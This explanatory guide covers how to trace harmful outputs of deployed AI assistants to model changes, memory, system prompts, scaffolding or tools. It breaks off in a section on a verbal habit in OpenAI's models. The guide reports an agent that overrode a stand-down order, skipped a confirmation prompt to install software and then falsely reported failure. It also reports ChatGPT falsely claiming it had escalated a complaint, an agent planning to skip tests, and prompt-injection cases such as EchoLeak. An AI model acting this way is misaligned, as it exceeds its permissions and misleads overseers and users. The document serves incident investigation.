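# Finding the cause of a deployed AI system's harmful behavior: model change, user memory or integrator setup

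## How model, memory, setup and user input combine in one output

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to a person's health or rights, property, the environment or infrastructure such as a power grid. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a similar definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Finding the cause of an incident is hard because a deployed assistant has many parts with several owners. The central part is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from the text it receives. The other parts are instructions, stored notes, search results and checking code.

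The company that trains the model is the model developer. An integrator is a business that builds a product on another company's model by adding prompts, data, tools or permissions. (OpenAI's documents use the word "developer" for the integrator, which is worth knowing before one reads them.)

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on a model it rents from a developer. Ruth, a customer of several years, writes that her back hurts again and that she started tablets for her heart last month, and asks whether she can go back to ibuprofen. The assistant replies that ibuprofen is fine for her, gives a dose and puts a packet in her basket. Her heart tablets are warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding when taken with ibuprofen, and a week later she is in hospital.

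The pharmacy finds three possible causes. The model developer had replaced the model with a newer version nine days before the conversation. The assistant's memory held a two-year-old note with the words "takes no regular medicines". The pharmacy's standing instructions contained the line "reassure the customer and avoid alarming language".

### One request, step by step

The code around the model, called scaffolding, combines Ruth's words with other input before sending them to the model. It also runs the model's tools and handles its output. The pharmacy wrote or bought this code and can change it with any software release.

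The assembled text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's words in every conversation. The pharmacy controls it, and an employee can quickly change a line without telling anyone outside the company. The model developer may have added instructions there too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the authority of messages by their source: OpenAI's system messages come first, then the integrator's messages, then the user's, and tool output has no authority by default. OpenAI may insert system messages that the integrator does not know about, and users may not know about OpenAI's messages or the integrator's. The pharmacy's engineers could therefore read their entire prompt and still miss an instruction that shaped the answer.

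A single line in a system prompt can substantially change a chatbot's output. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a modification to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Next the scaffolding adds memory, which is content kept from earlier sessions and given to the model later, such as saved facts, past chats, an agent's notes or shared documents. Personalization adapts answers to a user through memory, chosen settings or inferred traits. Ruth supplied the facts, but software chose which to save and chooses which to retrieve for each question. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. What ChatGPT derives from past chats can change as the product updates it, and the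 sources shown beneath an answer may not include every factor that shaped it.

A note can also become wrong without anyone changing it. Ruth's was true when the assistant saved it, but became false when her doctor prescribed warfarin. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, treats this as a general mechanism in which legitimate stored content becomes unsafe when a system reuses it outside the conditions under which it was valid.

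The user's message comes next. Ruth controls its wording, but not always how much of it reaches the model. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI truncates it, prioritising the newest and most relevant content, and the user may not know which parts are gone. If Ruth had mentioned warfarin a hundred messages earlier, the word might not have reached the model. User manipulation, which Ruth did not engage in, is deliberately writing input that gets the system to do what its rules forbid.

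The model can also call tools, which are programs such as a web search or a database lookup. The pharmacy's assistant uses an interaction checker run by an outside supplier. The scaffolding fills in the customer's current medicines from memory, but the list is wrong. The checker receives only ibuprofen and, working correctly, returns "no interactions found". The supplier can also change the database or limit the number of lookups at any time. Third-party material like this can also carry prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in something the system reads, such as a web page or email.

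The model then generates an answer from this combined input. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and a model change is a change in those weights, through new training or replacement by another version. The model developer controls the weights. The integrator only requests a model by name, and that name may not refer to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, describes "gpt-5.6" as an alias that routes requests to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. If a model developer points an alias to a different model, the integrator's customers get that model even though the integrator's code hasn't changed. The weights run on a serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model and return its output. The model developer or a cloud company operates this stack, and faults in it can change the model's behavior even when the weights stay the same.

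An output filter then checks the answer. The integrator or the model developer may run it, and either can adjust how strict it is. The pharmacy's filter looks for doses above the maximum on the label. Ruth's dose was ordinary, so the answer passed. The scaffolding then displayed the answer and put the packet in the basket, using permissions the pharmacy had granted. When an agent works through a long task, the cycle of tool call, result and new output repeats many times, and an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step.

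### Why behavior changes while the weights stay the same

A little notation makes the point quickly. An answer *y* is a random draw from a probability distribution

p(*y* | *s*, *m*, *u*, *t*; *w*, *c*)

where *s* is the system prompt, *m* the retrieved memory, *u* the user's message, *t* the tool results, *w* the weights, and *c* the settings and software of the serving stack. A model change alters *w*. A change in any of the other five can shift the distribution while *w* stays put. Filters and scaffolding can then alter or block what comes out. And because the answer is a draw, identical conditions can produce a sound reply on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws the same boundary from the company's side: its specification covers the model, while memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement belong to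 the wider product.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, provided a clear example in the spring of 2026, when users complained for weeks that it had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's own account of the fault, traces the complaints to three changes. Engineers had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before answering. A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of a resumed session instead of only once, which made Claude seem forgetful. A new line in the system prompt also limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, for most tasks, final answers to 100 words. Anthropic reports that its API, which integrators use to reach the model, was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the model's weights were also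 unaffected.

When engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and measured the effect, one evaluation showed that the word limit caused a 3% drop on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shipped the limit on April 16 together with Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed worse code that day could easily have blamed the new model.

The serving stack can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Because of the compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A user without access to the company's internal records would have had little reason to suspect the compiler.

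### Why one output can have several causes

Two papers describe a customer-service agent that wrongly issues a refund. In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), the customer only asked about a late parcel, and the agent issued the refund because its memory held a record of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the agent issued it because the incoming message contained an embedded command to ignore the rules and refund in full. The refund looks identical in both cases, but deleting the memory record could help only in the first, and screening messages for hidden commands only in the second.

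*Causal Agent Replay* also warns against blaming the step nearest the harm. The tool call that moved the money carried out a decision made one step earlier. Asking a language model to read the transcript and identify the step that caused the harm is also unreliable. The paper cites a best accuracy of about 14% for this on the Who&When benchmark.

A suspicious item in the record does not establish what caused the behavior. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which labels the causes of agent behavior across long tasks, includes a case in which a tool result contained an injected instruction, but the agent's action followed from the user's original request and the injection had no part in it. In another case, an instruction in persistent memory was the primary cause of a later disclosure, and the tool calls in between only carried out that instruction.

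At least four different causes could have produced the same answer on Ruth's screen. The new model version may ask fewer follow-up questions than the old one. The model may have given more weight to the outdated note than to her mention of heart tablets. The line about reassurance may have led it to leave out a warning, or it may have relied on the interaction checker's clean result.

The histories can also combine. The note and the line about reassurance had been there for a long time, apparently without harm, and may have become dangerous only with the new version. That would be an interaction, meaning that the joint effect of two or more factors differs from the sum of their separate effects. An investigator can measure it by replay, which means rerunning the recorded incident many times under known conditions.

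### Factors that predispose, precipitate and come last

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

System factors predispose an agent to fail. They lie in its development and in whatever stays the same from one use to the next, and consist of training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to the particular task or environment and trigger the failure. They include an unclear task, a broken or overly powerful tool, and outdated, false or planted information. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, when the agent fails to observe an input, understand its significance, choose a suitable action or carry it out properly. "Cognitive" here refers to observable flaws in output or behavior and does not assume a human-like mind.

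In Ruth's case, the system factors are the new version's tendencies, the line about reassurance and the code that feeds the checker from memory. The paper has no separate heading for stored memory, but a note about one customer is contextual by its criterion, because it differs from user to user. The cognitive error is that the answer did not account for the heart tablets. Ezell and colleagues hold that cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who identifies only the error has described the incident but explained very little.

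They also warn that the line between system and context can blur. Their example is a reward function, the scoring rule used in training, which is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. The same is true of the pharmacy's line about reassurance. They list a system prompt that encourages bad behavior under system factors, and a conflict between system prompt and user prompt under context. They advise using whichever category best helps to find a remedy. That is sensible for a single case, but two investigators could file the same incident differently, which makes counts by category across many incidents hard to trust.

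The scheme yields hypotheses, each of which requires particular records to test. Ezell and colleagues show this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The email was the contextual trigger, and the scaffolding failed to filter it. They could not determine from public information whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway.

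For the pharmacy the practical matter is whom to call and what to ask for.

| Component | Who controls it | Typical sign | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model developer | Behavior shifts across many products after a version switch | Return to the earlier version, or retrain |
| Serving stack | Model developer or cloud host | Erratic faults on identical input; stray characters; differences between platforms | Reverse the software or routing change |
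| System prompt | Integrator, and the model developer for its own messages | One product misbehaves while others on the same model do not | Remove or rewrite the line |
| Scaffolding | Integrator | Lost context, wrong tool inputs, repeated steps | Repair the code |
| Memory | User supplies content; the product's software stores and selects it | Trouble follows one user or one shared store, and stops when memory is off | Correct or delete the entry and anything derived from it |
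| User message | User | Harm follows wording built to get around a rule | Strengthen refusals; restrict the account |
| Tools and outside content | Third party; the integrator grants access | False data, hidden instructions or errors in a tool result | Block the source, repair the tool, narrow permissions |
| Output filter | Integrator or model developer | Harmful answers of a known type start to pass | Restore or extend the check |

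The signs can suggest a cause but don't prove it. Code that managed the conversation history made Claude Code forgetful, though the problem looked like a weaker model. Misattribution means naming the wrong component as the cause and therefore applying the wrong fix. It is harmful because the wrong fix can look like progress. If the pharmacy deletes Ruth's note, Ruth is safer, but every other customer with a two-year-old note still faces the risk she did.

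### Cause and responsibility

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the stricter legal definition, under which C is a cause of E if E would not have occurred but for C. The looser definition suits systems whose output is sampled at random. For these systems, the investigator compares the probability of the harm under the recorded conditions with its probability when one factor is removed and everything else starts out the same.

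The test is known to miss some causes. Suppose the stale note and the line about reassurance were each enough to produce the bad answer. Removing either one alone would leave the answer bad, so by the strict test neither is a cause. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) gives the example of two drivers who collide at an intersection, one texting and the other running a red light. The crash would have happened without the texting, so the test does not count the texting driver as a cause, though most people would. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) classifies such cases as overdetermination and concludes that definitions based on necessity alone cannot handle them.

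Finding the cause is also harder when the system makes a sequence of decisions. If the investigator removes Ruth's note, the interaction checker receives a different list and may return a different result, so the later steps no longer happen under the recorded conditions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution* proposes that an action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered version of events.

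For these reasons an investigator needs the wider notion of a contributing factor, which is anything that, together with other conditions, helped bring about the harm. Every but-for cause is a contributing factor, but so are some conditions whose removal alone would not have prevented the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) similarly recommends speaking of "a" cause rather than "the" cause, which avoids an argument over which cause mattered most.

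The same paper separates causal responsibility from moral responsibility and from the responsibility that comes with a role. The pharmacy's role may oblige it to keep medicine lists current, whatever the new model version did. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), legal liability requires the defendant to be a but-for cause, and the legal system must then choose which of many contributing factors it will hold someone responsible for. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) holds that nobody can be blameworthy for an outcome without being responsible for it. It also holds that when moral responsibility follows from social norms and expectations, it need not involve causation.

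Intuition is unreliable for making these distinctions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* found that participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI, even when both had made the same decision or performed the same action. In the pharmacy's inquiry, that tendency would make people more likely to conclude that Ruth should have named her tablets, or that whoever wrote the line about reassurance is at fault, before anyone has tested the model or the note.

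## Securing the records and judging what they can show

The pharmacy hears about Ruth from the hospital a week after the conversation. Since then, the assistant has answered many other customers, the model developer may have released another update, and an employee now wants to correct the outdated note about her medicines. These are routine changes, but they can erase evidence an investigator needs. The first job is to copy what still exists, starting with whatever will be lost soonest.

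### Memory first

Memory is the most fragile record because people and software keep changing it. Ruth can edit or delete her saved facts. The assistant may overwrite an old note with a new one the next time she logs in. A well-meaning support worker may well advise her to clear the memory.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, wrote to OpenAI's support team to report that the chatbot had fed his delusions for nearly a month. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. Deleting those memories would have removed part of the evidence for his complaint.

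A useful copy of the notes includes their current text, the date of each entry, the conversation it came from, older versions from backups, and any summary the software derived from it. The most important item to include is the list of entries the software retrieved for the conversation in question. The stored notes show only what the assistant could have received, so the retrieval log or the assembled input is needed to establish what it did receive. If the software never fetched Ruth's two-year-old note that day, the note did not affect the answer.

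The pharmacy also has to stop the harm, but acting hastily can destroy evidence. Switching off medicine advice protects customers and leaves the records unchanged. Deleting notes and rewriting the prompt may also protect customers, but it alters the evidence, and the law may limit such changes before the authorities know of the incident.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case in which clean-up began before the damage had been fully inventoried. An AI agent in a university laboratory had installed software without permission. Eighteen hours later, a second agent, whose job was to review the first one's work, found one unauthorised package and removed it. This clean-up also added a rule to the first agent's configuration. On the third day, a forensic review found 107 unauthorised directories and an overwritten registry that no longer listed any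 of the laboratory's 17 original tools. The laboratory could rebuild the registry because it knew what the file had contained, and luckily the first clean-up had not destroyed anything needed for the second.

### The remaining records, in order

The next record to secure is the model version. The pharmacy's code may have logged only the alias it requested, so the pharmacy has to ask the developer which weights served Ruth's request at that minute. It should also ask the developer to keep that version and its predecessor available, because developers retire old models, and after that nobody outside the company can compare the two. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators access to the same version in the same runtime environment, on the company's premises if necessary.

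The record of the model version should also contain the serving settings, including the temperature and the random seed. The temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and the seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. Ezell and colleagues ask for both in an incident report.

Saving the seed may not be enough to reproduce a run, however. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each snapshot under the original seed. The test did not involve a language model. Nine of the 24 restored runs diverged from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 of the 24 did when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they did not include how far the program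 had got in its random sequence. When they saved that position too, every restored run matched. The final result of the task was the same in all the runs, so the experiment leaves open whether such small divergences would change what a model does. Still, the position is easy to save, and an investigator can save it only while the system is running.

The pharmacy needs the system prompt that was live at the time, which may differ from a saved draft. If the developer added instructions of its own, only the developer can supply them. The pharmacy also needs the scaffolding's release number, its configuration switches and the logs of each part, including the output filter.

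Tool records cover the permissions the assistant held, the exact query it sent and the exact reply. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In Ruth's case, the basket shows whether the assistant added the packet before or after it wrote the advice.

The transcript comes last because several parties usually hold a copy. Ruth has what appeared on her screen. The conversation's identifier is also worth recording, since a company can use it to find the matching logs. But the text on a screen is only part of a transcript. The investigator needs the full input that the scaffolding assembled for every call to the model. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 184 failures in Who&When, a benchmark whose logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. In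 at least 21% of the failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from those logs.

The table shows who holds each record and how it disappears. The last column uses the three kinds of cause in Ezell and colleagues' framework: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

| Record | Who holds it | How it disappears | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store, edit history, retrieved entries | Integrator; the user sees part | User or staff delete it; software overwrites it | Contextual factors |
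| Exact model version | Model developer | Developer retires it or redirects the alias | All three, mainly through replay |
| Serving settings and software | Model developer or cloud host; integrator for the settings it sent | A software update replaces them; logs expire | All three, mainly through replay |
| System prompt as deployed | Integrator; model developer for its own messages | Someone edits it without keeping versions | System factors |
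| Scaffolding version and logs | Integrator | A new release replaces it; logs expire | System factors |
| Tool permissions, queries and results | Integrator and tool supplier | Staff revoke permissions; supplier updates its data | Contextual factors |
| User messages and outside content | Integrator, model developer, user | Retention period ends; user deletes the chat | Contextual factors |
| Model responses, actions and reasoning | Integrator and model developer | Retention period ends; reasoning may never reach the integrator | All three |

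An outside investigator can do less about expired logs than about any other lost evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation starts, and keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. The retention periods they quote date from May 2025 and should not be relied on now. Retention periods vary by company, product and contract, and under some contracts the developer keeps nothing. The pharmacy should read the terms that applied on the day of Ruth's conversation and, on the first day, ask everyone who holds records in writing to preserve them.

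Each copy then needs a note of who made it and when, and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's content, which anyone can later recompute to confirm that the file is unchanged. The records contain Ruth's health data, so few people should see them in full. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for the incident report and complete ones for investigators who request them.

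### What each record can test

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of record and mark which kinds of cause each one is relevant to. For example, if the logged query to the interaction checker contains ibuprofen and warfarin and the reply was still "no interactions found", the supplier's database is at fault. If the query contains only ibuprofen, the supplier did nothing wrong, and the next things to check are the code and the memory that filled in the list. The pharmacy can tell these cases apart from one line of the log, without the model's weights or an expert in language models.

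Investigating the other possible causes requires other records, though records rule out causes more easily than they confirm them. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for each new version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods behind it and any changes to scaffolding. That log would show whether the developer had tried to make the new version ask fewer questions, but not whether the change affected Ruth's answer. Likewise, the deployed prompt would confirm only that the line about reassurance was in use.

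The scheme works best as a minimum list. Its marks are not weighted, so a model's reasoning trace gets the same three marks as its responses and actions, although the two differ greatly in reliability. Ezell and colleagues also do not mark the user's prompt as useful for finding cognitive errors, but the error in Ruth's case is that the answer ignored her heart tablets, and no one can see that without reading her message next to the answer.

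EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that an email with hidden instructions could trigger, shows what happens when most of the list is missing. Security researchers found the flaw and Microsoft then fixed it, but the public advisories did not include the design of Copilot's filters, and the kinds of email that would trigger the failure were poorly understood. Ezell and colleagues could therefore name a contributing factor of each kind but could not explain how each had worked.

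They list the records that would have settled the matter. Activity logs would show the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts and the output. Reasoning traces might show how the model had treated the hidden instructions. Documentation and change logs would describe the defences before and after the fix. These last records matter to anyone who uses the product, because outsiders cannot judge whether the fix is adequate or how much risk remains without knowing why the defences failed.

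### Asking the system what happened

When records are missing, investigators may turn to the assistant itself because it answers quickly and fluently. The laboratory incident that Cuadros and Maiga studied is a good test of such answers because detailed logs exist to compare them with.

The laboratory's main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could execute any command on its machine. It recommended installing a developer tool. The reviewing agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, objected, the head of the laboratory agreed to wait, and the main agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down. Six hours later, the head forwarded an enthusiastic thread about the tool for discussion. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to the laboratory's technical problems. The head replied "continué", meaning "go on", and the agent said it would install the tool with his approval and began in the same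 turn. When a confirmation prompt stopped the first command, the agent reran it with an option that skips confirmation. It then installed a package system-wide and tried a command that required administrator rights, which the machine blocked. Twelve minutes after he forwarded the thread, the head noticed and told the agent to stop.

The next day the agent reported the event to the reviewing agent, unprompted. It said that the installation had failed because a component was missing, and that the laboratory needed a better way to manage such components. When the head later questioned the agent in a structured debrief, it said it had violated a direct order, which it attributed to a persuasive article and a "critical weighting error" in its reasoning. Cuadros and Maiga contrast these two accounts, but their log also contains an earlier one, given right after the agent was stopped, in which it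 blamed a misunderstanding of "continué".

In its first report, the agent wrote that the process had failed, but the logs show that its commands had already installed 107 components and a system-wide package. An investigator who trusted the report would have had no reason to look for them.

The debrief's account of what the agent did fits the logs much better than its account of why, which is weak. In the key passage, the agent guessed at its reasoning, saying what its logic "was likely" to have been. It also said the instruction to stand down came earlier the same day, then a few lines later described that instruction as based on yesterday's information. The head's questions shaped the answers, and when a question implies that a model did wrong, the model can readily produce a matching confession. Cuadros and Maiga themselves treat the debrief as a generated narrative and rank logs, configuration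 files and the forensic record above it.

They recommend structured questioning over unprompted reports, which may repeat whatever framing the system had during the incident. That seems right for collecting leads, but it rests on one incident with one model, and one author built the system and took part in the events. Because each answer is sampled randomly, an investigator should ask the same neutral question many times and note how much the answers vary. The investigator should question a copy, and only after the records are secured, because a conversation with the live assistant can write new entries into the memory under investigation.

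A false account can also delay the start of an investigation. When Brooks realised what had happened to him, he told ChatGPT that someone had to report it to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks doubted this and asked again, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

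ChatGPT could do none of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic flag exists. Brooks was sceptical and contacted the support team himself, but a more trusting user would have waited while the logs aged. So when Ruth mentions that the assistant promised to pass on her complaint, the pharmacy should look for a ticket and assume that nobody has preserved anything until it finds one.

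### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace seems like better evidence than an interview because the model produced it before the harm and without an investigator's questions. It can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent explicitly wrote in its trace that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests on its code.

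The same research found that when developers penalise such thoughts in training, models can learn to hide the behavior. Ezell and colleagues also cite work from 2023 showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that leads to the answer. The presence of a detail in a trace is therefore stronger evidence than its absence. If the trace of Ruth's conversation includes the words "no regular medicines", the old note reached the model, but the note may have influenced the answer even if the trace never mentions it.

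Three results from 2026 suggest further caution, though none directly tests whether a trace is faithful. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, researchers gave models an incorrect claim in mathematics or logic. They presented it either as part of the model's own earlier thought or, in identical words, as a message from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from one of these other sources. A false statement that passes without comment in a trace is therefore poor evidence that the model checked it and found it sound.

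A second result indicates that a model's internal state can contain signs of trouble that never appear in the text. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to detect failed runs of customer-service agents, many of which ended with a fluent and polite reply. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector that used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working, scored 0.79. One that used the wording of the agent's turns scored 0.55, and a language model asked to judge the runs scored 0.43. The agent was a small model that mostly failed by giving up early, so these figures may not carry over to a harmful answer from a large model.

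Chen and colleagues compared the value of different records by giving an automated investigator complete logs of failed runs and then withholding parts. When they removed the inputs each component had received, the investigator's accuracy at naming the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 19%, even though the logs still contained everything the components had written. They conclude that the important gap in most logs is the information each component had when it acted, and that its reasoning text matters less. A pharmacy that can negotiate only one kind of extra logging with its suppliers should ask for the assembled inputs each component received.

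### Letting a language model read the log

An agent's log can run to hundreds of pages, so companies would like a language model to read it and identify the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works. The benchmark contains 184 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer research-style questions. Three experts labelled each attempt with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the attempt succeed.

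They tested three ways of reading a log. In the first, the model receives the whole log at once and identifies the agent that made the mistake and the step where it happened. In the second, it reads one step at a time, checks each for a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds. The third is a binary search, in which the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

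Reading the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% correct, but worst at naming the step, where it did worse than random guessing. Reading step by step was best at naming the step, with 14.2% correct, against about 12% for a random guess. No method was good at both tasks. Accuracy fell as logs grew, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods named the correct step almost none of the time.

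Those experiments mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and later work has had better results. Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with complete inputs and outputs, and had an AI agent search the logs as a programmer would. The agent identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it identified the right step in 33.3% of cases.

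| Method | Logs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Who&When, outputs only | 21% | 12% |
| Whole log at once, Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, outputs only | 53.5% | 9% |
| Step by step, Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, outputs only | 32% | 14.2% |
| Binary search, Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, outputs only | 41% | 14% |
| Agent searching the log, Chen and colleagues | New failures, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
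| The same agent with reruns, Chen and colleagues | New failures, full records | 66.7% | 33.3% |

(The Who&When rows average four test settings. The last two rows use different failures and, for the most part, a correct answer to compare with, so they are not a like-for-like comparison.)

Naagarajan and Streif audited the higher scores that followed. The best published system they found names the right step in 52% of the Who&When failures from automatically assembled teams and in 28% of those from a team that people designed. Fixed rules that don't use the logs, such as always naming the first step or always the last, get 16% and 12%. The best tools therefore show skill on this benchmark, but others do not. One published method, run with its official code, scored 15.1%, just below the rule that always names the first step.

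Newer tools are improving. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) pass the log through a language model and train a second program on that model's internal activations, using about 2,500 successful and failed runs. They report gains of 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points over the strongest rival tested on the two parts of Who&When. But a tool that is right about half the time on short logs, and less often on long ones, cannot support a finding against a particular company.

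A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer. Experts spent some 84 hours labelling Who&When and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues also use a different rule from Zhang and colleagues. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that later step. In Ruth's case, their rule would identify the interaction checker or the output filter, if either was supposed to catch such an answer, while Zhang and colleagues' rule could lead back to the code that filled in the list of medicines. Those parts have different owners. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds with a benchmark in which experts label failures from several perspectives, and expresses doubt that fully automated labelling can be reliable for logs this complex.

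A failed run sometimes has no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, looking for an action after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. The share depends heavily on the setting, and it was 87.4% for a stronger agent on telephone-support tasks. A tool that must always identify a decisive step will output one even when none exists, and the output will look equally confident.

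Automated reading can still help narrow the search. Across the hand-designed team's failures as a whole, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused trouble, so a company with hundreds of similar complaints can learn which component to examine first. In a single case, investigators can use automated reading to choose a few steps to test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a person or model that only reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. To do that, an investigator has to change something and run the system again.

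## Using timing and affected groups to test for a model change

The model developer moved the pharmacy to a new version nine days before Ruth's conversation, so the new version is an obvious possible cause of the bad answer. The pharmacy can check this with records it already has, before rerunning anything. If the new version was the cause, similar answers should have become more common when the pharmacy switched, and they should be more common among customers who were served by the new version than among those who weren't.

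### Lining up reports with changes

The work starts with a list of every change to any component, however routine. Each entry needs the date the change began, the date of any rollback, and the share of traffic it reached. The pharmacy can fill in its own prompt edits and software releases, but it has to ask the developer about changes to the weights and serving stack, and about any small trials of new versions.

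The next step is to plot the daily rate of the bad behavior per conversation. It is better to count the behavior in stored conversations than to rely on complaints, because people complain late and a newspaper story can double complaints overnight while the system stays the same. The pharmacy could pull every conversation in which a customer asked about a painkiller and mentioned another medicine, hide the dates and version names, and have a pharmacist mark the answers that lack a warning.

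A timeline is most useful for ruling changes out. If the pharmacist finds the same bad answers at the same rate in the month before the switch, the new version did not start the problem. Showing that a change caused the problem is harder, because companies often release several changes on the same day, and a gradual rollout has no single date to compare with the start of the problem.

### Comparing rates between groups

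Comparing groups helps where dates alone cannot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pharmacist finds these shares of answers without a warning:

| Customers | 16 days before the switch | 16 days after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines note more than a year old | 3% | 12% |
| Newer note, or none | 2% | 3% |

The share rose by 9 points among customers with an old note and by 1 point among the others. Subtracting one rise from the other gives

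(12 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 8 points,

which is the part of the increase that a general worsening cannot explain. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. In this example an old note was fairly harmless under the old version and the new version was fairly harmless without an old note, so the pharmacy should look at the two together.

The calculation assumes that the percentages in both groups would have changed in the same way if the developer had not switched versions. That could be wrong, because customers with old notes may be older and take more medicines, and a local clinic may have started prescribing more warfarin that month. The pharmacy can check whether the two groups' percentages changed in the same way in earlier months. It should also write the counts beside the percentages, because 12% of 25 customers is three people.

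Several patterns come up often enough to list, along with the ways they can mislead.

| Pattern | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The rate jumps on one date in every product that uses the model | Model change | A serving change can also reach every product, and publicity raises complaints everywhere |
| The new version does worse than the old one over the same days | Model change | The new version may come with a new prompt, or attract harder questions |
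| One product is affected and others on the same model are not | The integrator's prompt or scaffolding | That product may be the only one that brings out a fault in the weights |
| One optional setting is affected | The setting's instructions | Training for that setting may have changed the weights |
| The same users are affected again and again | Memory | Routing may keep sending a user to the same faulty server |
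| A scattered share of requests is affected, and the share differs by platform | Serving stack | The developer may be trying new weights on a few users |
| The rate falls when someone undoes a change or adds an instruction | The component that was altered | An instruction can suppress a habit that training produced |

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's verbal habit from the first complaints back to the training process. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher at the company had also noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins, and asked for both words to be added to a check of its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this alarming at the time.

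With GPT-5.4 the habit grew more obvious, and OpenAI split the mentions by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. One of these, "Nerdy", produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate compared with everyone else's is

- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7 times the average for all of ChatGPT
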